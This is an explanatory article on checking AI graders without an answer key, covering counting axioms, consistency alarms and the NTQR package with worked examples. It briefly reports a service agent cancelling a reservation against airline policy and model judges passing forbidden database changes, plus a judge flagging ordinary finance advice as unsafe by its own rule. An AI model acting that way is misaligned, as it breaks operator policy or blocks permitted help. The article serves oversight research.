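# Checking an evaluator of AI systems when there is no answer key

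## The problem of grading a grader without an answer key

Developers and researchers now routinely use AI systems to grade the work of other AI systems. One language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes an answer, and another marks it pass or fail. Anyone who has the correct marks can check the grader by comparing its marks with them, but very often nobody has them. Evidence about the grader then has to come from a second grader or from a statistical method that analyzes the pattern of marks, and either of those may be wrong too. Unsupervised evaluation is the study of how to estimate graders' accuracy without knowing the correct marks.

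*Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, a worked example in the documentation of NTQR, a software package for unsupervised evaluation, illustrates the difficulty with a small experiment. PaLM 2, an older Google model, worked through 281 arithmetic problems such as (−1 + 7 + 7 + 9) × (−3 × −1 × 3 × 4), writing out each step. Other models then checked its solutions for mistakes. Google's Gemini Pro marked 254 of the 281 solutions correct and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo marked 47 correct, and the two disagreed on 219 solutions.

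Both graders are several generations old, but the same problem arises with any newer pair. On each of those 219 solutions, one of the two is wrong. Gemini Pro may have accepted bad arithmetic, GPT-4-Turbo may have rejected good arithmetic, or both may have happened often. A person with a calculator could find out in about a day, but without a way to check the arithmetic, they would have only the graders' marks to go on.

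### The basic quantities, on ten items

A *judge* is a model or person that gives each item one label from a fixed set, such as pass or fail. An *evaluator* is a method for estimating how accurate the judges are. The *answer key* is the list of correct labels, whether or not anyone has it. Here are ten invented items with the key filled in.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
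| Answer key | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Judge 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Judge 2 | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

In practice only the two judges' rows are visible. Anyone can use them to tally *response counts*, which are how often each judge gave each label and how often each group of judges gave each combination of labels. Judge 1 gave 4 passes and 6 fails, and Judge 2 gave 7 passes and 3 fails. Both judges passed three items (1, 2 and 7) and both failed two (9 and 10). Judge 1 alone passed item 3, and Judge 2 alone passed items 4, 5, 6 and 8.

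The other quantities depend on the answer key. *Prevalence* is the share of items with a given correct label, here 60% for pass and 40% for fail. *Label accuracy* is the share of the items with a given correct label that a judge labels correctly. Judge 1 passed three of the six items that should pass (50%) and failed three of the four that should fail (75%). Judge 2 passed five of those six (83%) and failed two of those four (50%).

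It is useful to measure label accuracy separately for pass and fail, because a judge that never catches a bad answer can still match another judge's overall accuracy. Judge 1 is right on six items of ten. A judge that passed everything without reading it would also be right on six of ten, with a label accuracy of 100% on pass and zero on fail.

A few symbols save words later. Let Q be the number of items, Q(pass) the number whose correct label is pass, R(pass) the number of passes a judge gave, and C(pass) the number of those passes that were correct. Then:

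- prevalence of pass = Q(pass) / Q
- label accuracy on pass = C(pass) / Q(pass)
- share of all items right = (C(pass) + C(fail)) / Q

The last line equals the average of the two label accuracies, weighted by prevalence. For Judge 1 that is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60. Without the key, only Q and the R's are known.

### The dilemma

Suppose someone offers an evaluator that takes in the two visible rows and returns the answer that Judge 1 is right 60% of the time. How would anyone know that the evaluator was correct? Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, named this the evaluation dilemma. Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel, a researcher at the firm Data Engines, had in mind the statistical methods that have grown up since Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on grading doctors. Some of these methods carry settings for how often the judges are likely to err. The settings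 may be perfectly good. But to act safely on the result, somebody has to check that they fit these judges on these items, and that check brings in something further to verify. Corrada-Emmanuel drew the outcome as a nest of brackets with no outermost pair:

… ( validator 2 ( validator 1 ( grader of experts ( experts ) ) ) ) …

The experts are the judges, the grader of experts is the evaluator, and the whole series is the *validation chain*.

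His claim about the chain has two halves. It is endless whenever the evaluator encodes information other than the observed test responses. It is finite whenever the evaluator uses purely algebraic functions of those responses, that is, formulas that combine the response counts by operations such as adding, multiplying and taking roots, with nothing for the user to set. In the finite case the brackets close:

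( validator of grader ( grader of experts ( experts ) ) )

The argument for the finite half starts from the fact that every test has a finite number of items. If the test size and the numbers of judges and labels are known, one can write a complete set of equations linking the hidden quantities, such as prevalence and label accuracy, to the response counts. Anyone can then check an evaluator's output against those equations. The equations involve only counts, so using them doesn't require deciding whether any theory of arithmetic, law or medicine is right. Determining whether the chain really ends there requires more technical background.

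The claim has become stronger over time. In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) wrote that his method would ameliorate a "principal/agent monitoring paradox". The method was guaranteed correct for judges that err independently, but a user has no direct way to know whether they do. A year and a half later, in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) wrote that algebraic evaluation "can cap monitoring chains after one step". The front page of the NTQR package, *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, also offers a way to stop infinite monitoring chains, but warns that the tools should complement other safety measures.

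Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates the problem with a story from Plato. In Book VI of the *Republic*, a ship's owner who knows hardly more about navigation than anyone else on board must hand command to one of the crew. Every sailor claims to be the best qualified, but probably none of them knows what the job involves. A vote doesn't help when the voters are ignorant or biased. Corrada-Emmanuel replaces the vote with an exam. The owner tests the sailors on navigation without an answer key and tries to rank them from their responses. A further question is whether the owner could also tell if the sailors were making the same mistakes.

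The arithmetic experiment turned out a lot like the ship. A third model, from the French company Mistral, also marked the 281 solutions, and like Gemini Pro it passed 254 of them. Let the three vote and the majority passes 236. This dataset does come with a key, though, and by the key only 44 solutions were sound. The majority was right on 83 of the 281, about 30%. GPT-4-Turbo, the outvoted sailor, had caught 211 of the 237 bad solutions, where Gemini Pro caught 21. (It was no great navigator either: it rejected 23 of the 44 good ones.)

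Corrada-Emmanuel points out that a grader can reduce almost any piece of work to a pass or fail mark. If a language model grades the sailors' essays this way, the marks form a two-label test like the one in the table. Scores from 0 to 100 work the same way with more labels, and the choice between the formats depends on how much precision the application needs.

### Consistency and soundness

An evaluation can be good in two senses. It is *consistent* if it agrees with the observed responses and with arithmetic, and *sound* if it is true.

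Even with the top row of the ten-item table covered, we can show that some claims are false because they are inconsistent with the remaining rows. "Both judges are right on every item" is false because the judges disagree on five items and cannot both be right about any of those. We can tell this without knowing what the items were about. "Judge 1 correctly passed five items" is also false, since Judge 1 passed only four.

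The claim that Judge 1 is right on every item and Judge 2 on five is consistent with the visible rows, since it would be true if the key matched Judge 1's row. The reverse claim, that Judge 2 is right on every item and Judge 1 on five, fits the same responses equally well. The two claims can't both be true. By the real key both are false, but we can only find that out by uncovering the top row. Without a key, we can therefore establish only consistency. Soundness depends on whether the premises of the evaluation are true, and the key is the list of those truths.

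Agreement between judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Both judges passed item 7, and both were wrong. Had they agreed on all ten items, both could have been right every time or wrong every time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds on the fact that disagreement shows the judges can't all be perfect, while full agreement leaves that possible.

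Published work still relies on agreement between graders. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam. Two newer models graded the same 2,634 responses as correct or incorrect and agreed on 97.6% of them. This supports the paper's conclusion that the experiment's main result does not depend on which of the two models does the grading. It also shows that at least one of them was wrong on each of the roughly 63 responses where they disagreed. Agreement alone does not show that the grades on the other 2,571 are correct, since both models can make the same mistake.

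### Why the key is so often missing

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives two common reasons for not having an answer key. The first is that a company that automates a job with language models then wants to automate the supervision too, because panels of human markers take more time and money than it will spend. The second is that people may not know the right answers, because the models they supervise are smarter than they are or do work that no human involved understands. In that case, more money would not produce an answer key.

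Using a language model as a judge to save money is now ordinary research practice. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) started with 14,171 papers from four language technology conferences and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with the most common text-generation tasks. Fewer than 1% of these papers used a model judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, passing for the first time the share that used human evaluation, which had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the model judge against people. The survey also used language models to read the papers, and the researchers hand-labelled 110 papers to check how reliable those readings were. On whether a paper used a model judge, the models' final answer matched the human one 95% of the time, while two human annotators matched each other 89% of the time.

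The use of AI models as judges has spread well beyond computer science. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, note that it has reached the social sciences and attribute its appeal to low cost, scale and strong agreement with human judgments. According to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), most public rankings of AI systems also depend on scores from model judges, so changing the judge can change the ranking.

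In customer service, a model judge without an answer key can miss most failures. A benchmark for service agents has a gold answer, which is what the customer database ought to contain after the conversation. A deployed service has no gold answer, so a language model reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations both ways. The model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but matched the gold scoring on only 56.2%. Of the 1,007 conversations that failed the gold scoring, it passed 929. In one of these, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it, and the chat ended politely. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better but still passed 6 of 11 forbidden database changes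 that human reviewers had confirmed.

To check the gold scoring itself, Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. The gold scoring matched their final labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in an estimated 82% of cases. The two people had agreed with each other on 84% before they met to settle their differences. On whether the agent had followed company policy, they initially agreed on 65%, although both were using the same policy document.

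An answer key sometimes comes partly from the evaluators it is used to grade. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares how well 60 designs of model judge mark answers correct or incorrect, which requires a key. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on an item, their majority verdict became the key, and people decided only the remaining items. So if 54 or more designs make the same mistake on an item, the key contains that mistake, and any design that got the item right is marked wrong.

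Judges also apply different standards to some questions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether chatbot answers were safe, without giving them reference answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers offering advice in regulated fields such as finance as unsafe because it held that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly did not. Anyone writing an answer key for those items would first have to define "safe".

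The checks below are ordered roughly by cost, starting with those that are free. The first is to count the possibilities that the responses allow. The next are to estimate accuracy from agreement and test the assumptions behind that estimate. The last are to ask a judge related questions and buy a few trusted answers. The results help determine when it is reasonable to stop checking.

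## Counting which grades the responses allow

Some evaluators report figures that no answer key could produce, and arithmetic alone can detect these errors. Judge 1 in the ten-item table passed four items and failed six. Suppose an evaluator reports that seven of the ten items deserved a pass, that three of the judge's passes were correct, and that one of its fails was correct. No answer key could produce all three figures, though each looks reasonable by itself.

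The judge gave six fails. If only one was correct, the other five went to items that deserved a pass. Together with the three items it passed correctly, that makes at least eight items that deserved a pass, but the evaluator reported seven. Corrada-Emmanuel works through this example in his 2025 paper on disagreeing experts. Changing any one of the three figures by one would make the report consistent: two correct passes, two correct fails, or eight items that deserved a pass.

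The same reasoning works for any two labels, so a will stand for pass and b for fail. An evaluation of one judge is a triple of whole numbers: Q(a), the number of items whose correct label is a (the a-items), and C(a) and C(b), the numbers of a-items and b-items the judge labels correctly. These three numbers determine the prevalence and both label accuracies, because Q(b) is Q − Q(a).

How many triples are there before anyone looks at the responses? Each item belongs in one of four boxes: a-items the judge got right, a-items it got wrong, b-items it got right and b-items it got wrong. An evaluation records only how many items each box holds. To count the ways of sharing Q items among four boxes, lay the items in a row and place three dividers among them. That makes Q + 3 positions, three of which hold dividers, and the number of ways to choose those three is

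(Q + 1)(Q + 2)(Q + 3) / 6

For ten items this is 11 × 12 × 13 / 6 = 286.

A judge can't have more correct a's than the number of a's it gave, and the same holds for b's. Judge 1 gave four a's and six b's, so it has at most four correct a's and six correct b's. The first limit removes 56 of the 286 triples and the second removes 20, which leaves 210. (One passage of the 2025 paper gives the counts before and after as 285 and 235, but a later passage correctly gives 286 and 210.) The impossible report is still among the 210, so these limits are too weak.

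### The counting axiom for one judge

A judge's a answers are either correct or wrong, and the wrong ones all fall on b-items. The number of b-items it got wrong is Q(b) − C(b). So R(a), the number of a's it gave, is C(a) + Q(b) − C(b), which rearranges to

C(a) − C(b) = R(a) − Q(b)

In words, the number of correct a-responses minus the number of correct b-responses equals the total number of a-responses minus the number of b-items. This is the counting axiom for a single judge. The impossible report violates it, since the left side is 3 − 1 = 2 and the right side is 4 − 3 = 1. In Judge 1's true evaluation, both sides are zero, so the axiom holds.

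The whole-number version of the equation in Corrada-Emmanuel's 2023 paper has a misprint, with R(b) where Q(b) belongs. For Judge 1, the misprinted equation requires 0 to equal 4 − 6, so it would rule out the truth. The percentage version, printed just above it, is correct. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) gives the whole-number relation correctly and calls any evaluation algorithm whose output violates it "certifiably wrong".

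C(a) can be any integer from 0 to R(a), and C(b) any integer from 0 to R(b). Once both are chosen, the axiom determines Q(b), which in turn determines Q(a). So (R(a) + 1)(R(b) + 1) triples remain, which for Judge 1 is 5 × 7 = 35.

Ten items with two labels have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answer keys, and grading Judge 1 against all of them produces the same 35 evaluations in total. Every triple that satisfies the axiom therefore belongs to at least one possible key. If the response counts are right, the axiom never rejects the true evaluation.

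| Test | a's and b's given | Triples before | Triples after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, 10 items | 4 and 6 | 286 | 35 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 281 arithmetic solutions | 47 and 234 | 3,777,484 | 11,280 |
| 1,000 items, evenly split | 500 and 500 | 167,668,501 | 251,001 |
| 1,000 items, lopsided | 900 and 100 | 167,668,501 | 91,001 |

In his own experiments, Corrada-Emmanuel reports the drop at 1,000 items, from 167,668,501 triples to about a quarter of a million. The surviving triples are not equally likely, so such a drop is not a gain in confidence. Of the 1,024 keys, 80 give Judge 1 its true evaluation, and only one makes it right on every item. Even weighting those keys equally would be an assumption about the items, and the counts can't support that assumption.

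### Why the score stays hidden

To measure how good a judge is, we need C(a) + C(b), the number of items it got right. The axiom gives us only C(a) − C(b), and even that requires assuming a value for Q(b). Corrada-Emmanuel attributes all the ambiguity of evaluating without a key to this mismatch.

Two items from the table show why the responses can't determine the sum. Judge 1 failed item 4, which deserved a pass, and passed item 7, which deserved a fail. If the correct labels of those two items were swapped, the key would still have six passes and the judge's responses would be the same, but its answers on both items would be right and its score would rise from six to eight.

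Suppose we know that six items deserve a pass. The axiom then makes C(a) equal to C(b), which leaves five possible evaluations, with scores of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of ten. An evaluator that reports six a-items and a score of 70% is wrong, because the score out of ten must be even. A reported score of either 20% or 80% would pass this check.

Without the number of a-items, every score from 0 to 10 is possible. The same is true for any single judge on any two-label test, because every possible score has an answer key that produces it. This check therefore cannot reveal an error in an evaluator that returns only an overall accuracy, like the one in the previous section that put Judge 1 at 60%. The user also has to ask for the prevalence and the two label accuracies.

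### Checking real output

Evaluators usually return rounded percentages. Related work has dealt with rounding in published results, where an answer key existed but readers saw only the scores. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, start from the known numbers of positive and negative items. In the simplest version of their test, a computer tries every possible combination of how many positives and how many negatives were classified correctly, looking for one that reproduces all the reported scores to within rounding. If there is none, either the scores or the description of the experiment must be wrong. They had used an earlier version on more than 100 papers about tracing blood vessels in retinal images, and concluded that most of the studies ranked algorithms by figures that were not directly comparable.

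The same method applies here. If six items in a ten-item test are a-items, the label accuracy on a can only be 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100%, so a report that gives both a prevalence of 60% and a label accuracy of 60% must contain an error. In larger tests the possible accuracies are closer together, so more false reports go undetected after rounding.

A failed check does not prove that the evaluator made a mistake. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, took scores averaged over several portions of a dataset and tested them as if they came from one pooled set. The scores were correct but failed the test. An evaluator that dropped the items a judge left blank could fail in the same way.

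Satisfying the equation is also not enough. In the arithmetic experiment, NTQR shows an estimation method that put Mistral's label accuracy on sound solutions at 103.6%. That estimate satisfies the equation exactly. To rule it out, a checker also has to test that every count is a whole number within its limits.

### Two judges at once

When two judges use two labels, every disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. Every agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Let G₁ and G₂ be the numbers of items each judge got right, D the number of disagreements and B the number of items both got right. Then

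G₁ + G₂ = D + 2B

In the ten-item table this is 6 + 7 = 5 + 2 × 4. Given the single-judge axiom for each judge, it is equivalent to the pair axiom that Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues derive in terms of response counts:

B = Q(b) − R₁(a) − R₂(a) + R(a,a) + C₁(a) + C₂(a)

Here R(a,a) is the number of items that both judges labelled a. For the table, B = 4 − 4 − 7 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 4, as it should. (The body of their paper prints Q(a) in place of Q(b), which would give 6. The appendix has it right.)

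The pair axiom can rule out claims that satisfy each judge's own axiom. Assume again that six items deserve a pass. Judge 1's axiom leaves five evaluations and Judge 2's leaves four, so there are 20 combinations. One of them has Judge 1 right on eight items and Judge 2 right on nine. Then B would have to be 6, but the judges agreed on only five items. Four other combinations fail in similar ways, which leaves 15. For example, one of the four has Judge 1 wrong on everything and Judge 2 right on nine items, but two judges who disagreed on only five items can't have scores that differ by nine.

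All five combinations ruled out are extreme, which is typical. NTQR's *Formal Verification of Unsupervised Evaluations* explains that comparing judges in pairs removes corners from the set of evaluations that the single-judge axioms leave. The comparison never restores an evaluation that a judge's own responses rule out, no matter who else takes the test.

Even when both judges' evaluations are known, the pair axiom gives only the total B. In the example, the four items that both judges got right could be two passes and two fails, which is the true split, or three passes and one fail.

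### More labels, and the NTQR package

With three labels, a judge can be wrong in more than one way, so two counts of correct answers no longer describe it fully. An evaluation becomes a table of counts with a row for each correct label and a column for each label the judge gave. Each row adds up to the number of items with that correct label, and each column to the number of times the judge gave that label. NTQR's *The Algebra and Geometry of the Axioms of Unsupervised Evaluation* builds the whole system from these two rules. With several judges, each column stands for a combination of labels, such as "a from the first judge and c from the second".

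Corrada-Emmanuel's 2025 paper expresses the rules for one judge as one equation per label. The equations add up to zero, so one is always redundant. Two labels therefore give one usable equation, and three labels give two.

The evaluations consistent with a grader's responses can be counted by splitting each column of responses among the correct labels. With three labels, a column of n responses can be split in (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 ways. In 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark for model judges, the grader says which of two chatbot answers is better or declares a tie. The benchmark's creators chose the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and declared 10 ties. Their responses are consistent with 21 × 66 × 66 = 91,476 of the 13,884,156 possible evaluations of them as graders.

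The number of possible joint evaluations grows very quickly with the number of judges. NTQR's *The Possible and Consistent Evaluation Sets* gives an example with three simulated judges, three labels and 20 items. If the answer key has 6, 8 and 6 items of the three labels, about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ joint evaluations are possible. Even across all possible keys, fewer than 71 million are consistent with the observed responses.

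NTQR is a free Python package that does this counting. Its name stands for the number of judges (N), tests (T), questions (Q) and possible responses (R). The user supplies the response counts and the labels, and there are no settings to tune. According to the front page of NTQR, the package uses three families of equations: counts for each correct label must add up to that label's total in the key, counts for a group of judges must match those for any smaller group within it, and counts over all correct labels must add up to the observed responses. Listing every set of grades that satisfies these equations soon becomes impractical, so the package's accuracy alarm uses linear programming, a standard way of finding the best solution that a set of linear equations and limits allows. The current version, 0.9, comes with a warning that it is for research and education only.

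The package needs checking too, because a program can have bugs even if the equations it applies are beyond doubt. The NTQR notebook on this subject tests the code on cases simple enough to work out by hand. If every item in the key has the same label, exactly one evaluation should survive. If one item differs, the number of survivors should equal the number of different response combinations the judges produced. On a simulated test with 67 such combinations, the code returned 67 evaluations. The notebook still calls the verification "patchy" and the "who-judges-the-judges?" problem inescapable. A user with a small test can also add up the survivors over all possible keys and compare the total with the result of the product formula, such as 35 for Judge 1.

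### Why majority voting always passes

An evaluator can use majority voting, taking the label that most judges chose for each item as correct and grading every judge against those labels. On any test, its output satisfies the single-judge axiom, the pair axiom and the axiom for every larger group of judges.

An evaluation that grades by majority vote passes every check because the majority's labels form a possible answer key. The axioms rule out only evaluations that no key could produce, and grading against any list of labels, however inaccurate, gives whole numbers that add up. An evaluation that used a key made by tossing a coin for each item would also pass.

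NTQR confirms this for the three models that graded PaLM 2's arithmetic. The majority's evaluation satisfies the axiom for all three judges, and so does the opposite evaluation, which assumes that the majority is wrong on every item. But GPT-4-Turbo's overall accuracy is 33% under the majority key, compared with 83% under the real answer key.

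## Testing whether all the judges can be good enough

An evaluator can pass the counting checks and still be badly wrong. Majority voting did both when it evaluated the graders of PaLM 2's arithmetic. But people who rely on a panel of judges often need to know only whether every judge is good enough for the job, not each judge's exact grade. The response counts can sometimes prove that at least one judge is not good enough.

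Suppose a company will use its two judges only if each of them labels at least 70% of the pass items and at least 70% of the fail items correctly. If no possible answer key would let both judges reach 70%, at least one of them falls short, whatever the real key is. A *consistency alarm* is a signal that the judges are in this position. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues, who built one for two labels in 2024, call it a logical alarm. The procedure has three steps:

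1. Fix the accuracy that every judge must reach.
2. List every possible make-up of the key, that is, every way of dividing the items among the correct labels. For ten items and two labels there are 11, from no passes and ten fails to ten passes and no fails.
3. For each make-up, work out the best accuracy that each judge's responses allow. If some make-up lets every judge meet the requirement, the alarm stays silent. If none does, it sounds.

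In the ten-item table, Judge 1 gave 4 passes and 6 fails, and Judge 2 gave 7 passes and 3 fails. If six items deserve a pass, Judge 1 can have passed at most four of them, or 67%. The other four deserve a fail, and Judge 2 can have failed at most three of those, or 75%. The same calculation for the make-ups on either side gives:

| Items that deserve a pass | Items that deserve a fail | Best pass accuracy open to both judges | Best fail accuracy open to both judges |
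|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 6 | 4 | 67% | 75% |
| 7 | 3 | 57% | 100% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 100% |

The six make-ups left out of the table are worse. No row has 70% in both columns, so the alarm sounds. The alarm is correct, because by the real key Judge 1 passed only half of the good items and Judge 2 failed only half of the bad ones. If the company had required 60%, the alarm would have stayed silent because of the row with six passes, even though neither judge reaches 60% on both labels. So the alarm can prove that a panel falls short, but its silence doesn't prove that the panel is good enough.

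The requirement has to cover both labels. If it covered only pass accuracy, both judges could score 100% under a key with four or fewer passes, so the alarm could never go off.

Sometimes a requirement for each label makes no sense. In a multiple-choice exam, for example, answer "b" to one question is unrelated to answer "b" to the next, so NTQR also lets the user set a required overall score. Each kind of requirement has a rule simple enough to apply by hand.

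### A limit from disagreements

When two judges give an item different labels, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on D of Q items, they have made at least D errors between them, so their error rates add up to at least D/Q. Both can therefore reach an overall accuracy of x only if

x ≤ 1 − D / (2Q)

The judges in the ten-item table disagree on five items. Their error rates must add up to at least 50%, so their accuracies can't both be above 75%.

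The rule ignores mistakes that the judges share. With two labels, the relation between two judges' scores in the previous section has a counterpart for their errors:

errors of Judge 1 + errors of Judge 2 = D + 2 × (items both got wrong)

For the table, this is 4 + 3 = 5 + 2 × 1, where the one shared mistake is item 7. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) proves a version of this relation for averages over a collection of classifiers, and credits Lacasse and colleagues with stating it in 2007 without a proof. The relation is attractive there for the same reason as here, because anyone can measure disagreement on unlabeled items. Counting the shared mistakes still requires an answer key.

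Judges can share many mistakes. Mistral and GPT-4-Turbo disagreed on 209 of the 281 arithmetic solutions, so they made at least 209 errors between them. They actually made 261, according to the answer key. The other 52 come from 26 solutions that both graded wrongly, which count as two errors each.

The argument extends to larger panels. On any item, at least as many judges are wrong as fall outside the largest group that gave the same label. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku also graded the arithmetic. It, Mistral and GPT-4-Turbo all agreed on 45 solutions and split two to one on 236. Each split means at least one wrong mark, so at least 236 of the panel's 843 marks are wrong. If all three graders had been right at least 75% of the time, they would have made at most 210 errors, so an alarm set at 75% overall would sound.

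Grading this panel's three judges by majority vote would give a combined 236 errors, the fewest possible under any answer key. Under the real key, they made 372.

### A limit from label totals

Now suppose the requirement is an accuracy of x on every label. If Q(a) items deserve label a, each judge must label at least x × Q(a) of them correctly, and no judge can do that without giving the label a at least that often. The judge who used the label least sets the limit:

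x × Q(a) ≤ the smallest number of a's that any judge gave

The same holds for every other label. Adding up these inequalities removes the unknown make-up of the key, because the numbers of items with each correct label always add up to Q. What remains is

x ≤ (sum over labels of the smallest count any judge gave) / Q

For the ten-item table, the rule's limit is (4 + 3)/10 = 70%. Trying every possible split of the items into pass and fail gave a slightly lower limit, 67%, because reaching exactly 70% would take about 5.7 pass items and 4.3 fail items, and the counts must be whole numbers. Apart from this rounding, the two methods agree. If an accuracy is within the rule's limit, every judge can reach it under some split of the items.

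The software gives the same results. NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers* runs the alarm on invented ten-item tests, requiring each of two judges to be right on more than half the items with each label. In the table below, the limits come from the hand rule and the last two columns come from the program's output.

| One judge's label totals | Other judge's label totals | Limit by the rule | Make-ups that let both judges exceed 50% | Alarm at 50% |
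|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 8, 2 | 40% | 0 of 11 | sounds |
| 2, 8 | 3, 7 | 90% | 4 of 11 | silent |
| 5, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 70% | 3 of 66 | silent |
| 5, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3 | 90% | 18 of 66 | silent |

The arithmetic graders are a real example. Mistral marked only 27 of the 281 solutions incorrect, so it can have caught more than half of the bad solutions only if there were at most 53 of them. GPT-4-Turbo marked only 47 solutions correct, so it can have accepted more than half of the good ones only if there were at most 93 good solutions and therefore at least 188 bad ones. No answer key can meet both conditions. Under the rule, the limit for this pair is (27 + 47)/281, or 26%.

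Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues ran the alarm with a 50% standard on all three pairs of graders, and only the pair of Mistral and GPT-4-Turbo set it off. According to the answer key, both fell below 50% on one type of solution. Mistral caught 26 of the 237 bad solutions, and GPT-4-Turbo accepted 21 of the 44 good ones. Claude Haiku met the standard, with 57% accuracy on bad solutions and 77% on good ones.

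A user can also set a different requirement for each label. The user then divides each label's smallest count by the accuracy required on that label, adds up the results, and sounds the alarm if the total is less than Q. Someone who wants 80% of bad arithmetic caught, but would tolerate a grader that accepts only 25% of good arithmetic, gets 27/0.8 + 47/0.25, or about 222. That is less than 281, so Mistral and GPT-4-Turbo can't both meet even this standard.

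### Twenty-five comparisons from MT-Bench

In two papers from 2025, Corrada-Emmanuel extends the alarm to three labels and tests it on the 25 MT-Bench comparisons. Label a is a vote for the first chatbot answer, and label b is a vote for the second. The two judges are GPT-4 and a single panel made up of the benchmark's creators.

| | a | b | tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
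| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Smaller of the two | 4 | 10 | 3 |

The smallest counts add up to 17, so the limit is 17/25, or 68%. In whole items it is two thirds. To exceed two thirds on every label, both judges would need a key with at most 5 a's, 14 b's and 4 ties, which makes only 23 items. A key with 6 a's, 15 b's and 4 ties lets both judges reach two thirds:

| | 6 a-items | 15 b-items | 4 ties |
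|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's creators | 5 right (83%) | 10 right (67%) | 4 right (100%) |
| GPT-4 | 4 right (67%) | 15 right (100%) | 3 right (75%) |

The remaining marks also fit. Of the six items the creators wrongly marked as ties, one is an a-item and five are b-items. Of the three items GPT-4 wrongly marked as b, two are a-items and one is a tie.

The 2025 papers report a lower figure, based on a search through all 351 possible make-ups of the key: the alarm would sound for any required accuracy above about 46%. But with the totals they print, the key above keeps the alarm silent at both 50% and 60%. The papers also differ on which judge has which totals, but this doesn't affect the limit because the rule treats the judges alike.

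One of the papers also lists the 25 comparisons individually. In this list, the creators' marks add up to 5, 10 and 10, and GPT-4's add up to 5, 18 and 2 instead of 4, 18 and 3. The rule again gives 17/25. The list also shows where the judges disagreed, which can only tighten the limit, and here tightens it slightly. The best key now has 6 a's, 16 b's and 3 ties, and the lowest accuracy for either judge is the creators' 10 out of 16 on the b-items, or 62.5%, which is still well above 46%.

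The front page of the current NTQR release has no correction. The software's output on the ten-item tests matches the hand rule, so the discrepancy may affect only this example.

This matters to anyone choosing a setting for the alarm. GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties, measured against a key built from human experts' votes. A user who relied on the 46% figure would expect an alarm set at 50% to catch the problem, but on the printed totals it would not.

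### Failures that leave the alarm silent

Two judges who agree on every item never trigger the alarm, even if both are wrong every time, because the unknown answer key could match their labels. Model judges are often wrong on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors left a panel of nine language models with the equivalent of about two independent votes.

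An alarm that uses only label totals also misses some disagreement between judges. Suppose two judges each pass five items out of ten but disagree about every item. Their totals are identical, so the limit from label totals is 100% and the alarm does not go off at any setting. The disagreement rule shows that their error rates add up to 100%. The alarm class that NTQR documents uses only label totals, so the disagreement rule is worth applying as well.

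Knowing which items the judges disagreed on helps even in less extreme cases. In the ten-item table, the totals alone allow both judges to reach 67% on both labels. Adding the pair counts, which show how often the two judges gave each combination of labels, lowers the best possible result to 60%. An alarm set at 65% would therefore go off only if it used the pair counts.

Background knowledge about the answer key can also make the alarm more sensitive. Claude Haiku and Mistral don't set it off at 50%, although Mistral missed nearly nine tenths of the incorrect arithmetic. Their totals are consistent with both being adequate only if PaLM 2 made between 12 and 53 mistakes. It actually made 237. Anyone who knew that it had made at least 54 could rule out every key on which both judges are adequate, and the alarm would go off.

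NTQR's documentation also suggests reversing this reasoning. If the user trusts the judges to meet a standard, the make-ups that remain possible give a range for the prevalence of each label. That range may be wrong if the judges don't meet the standard. With Claude Haiku and Mistral, this method would put the number of bad solutions at 53 or fewer.

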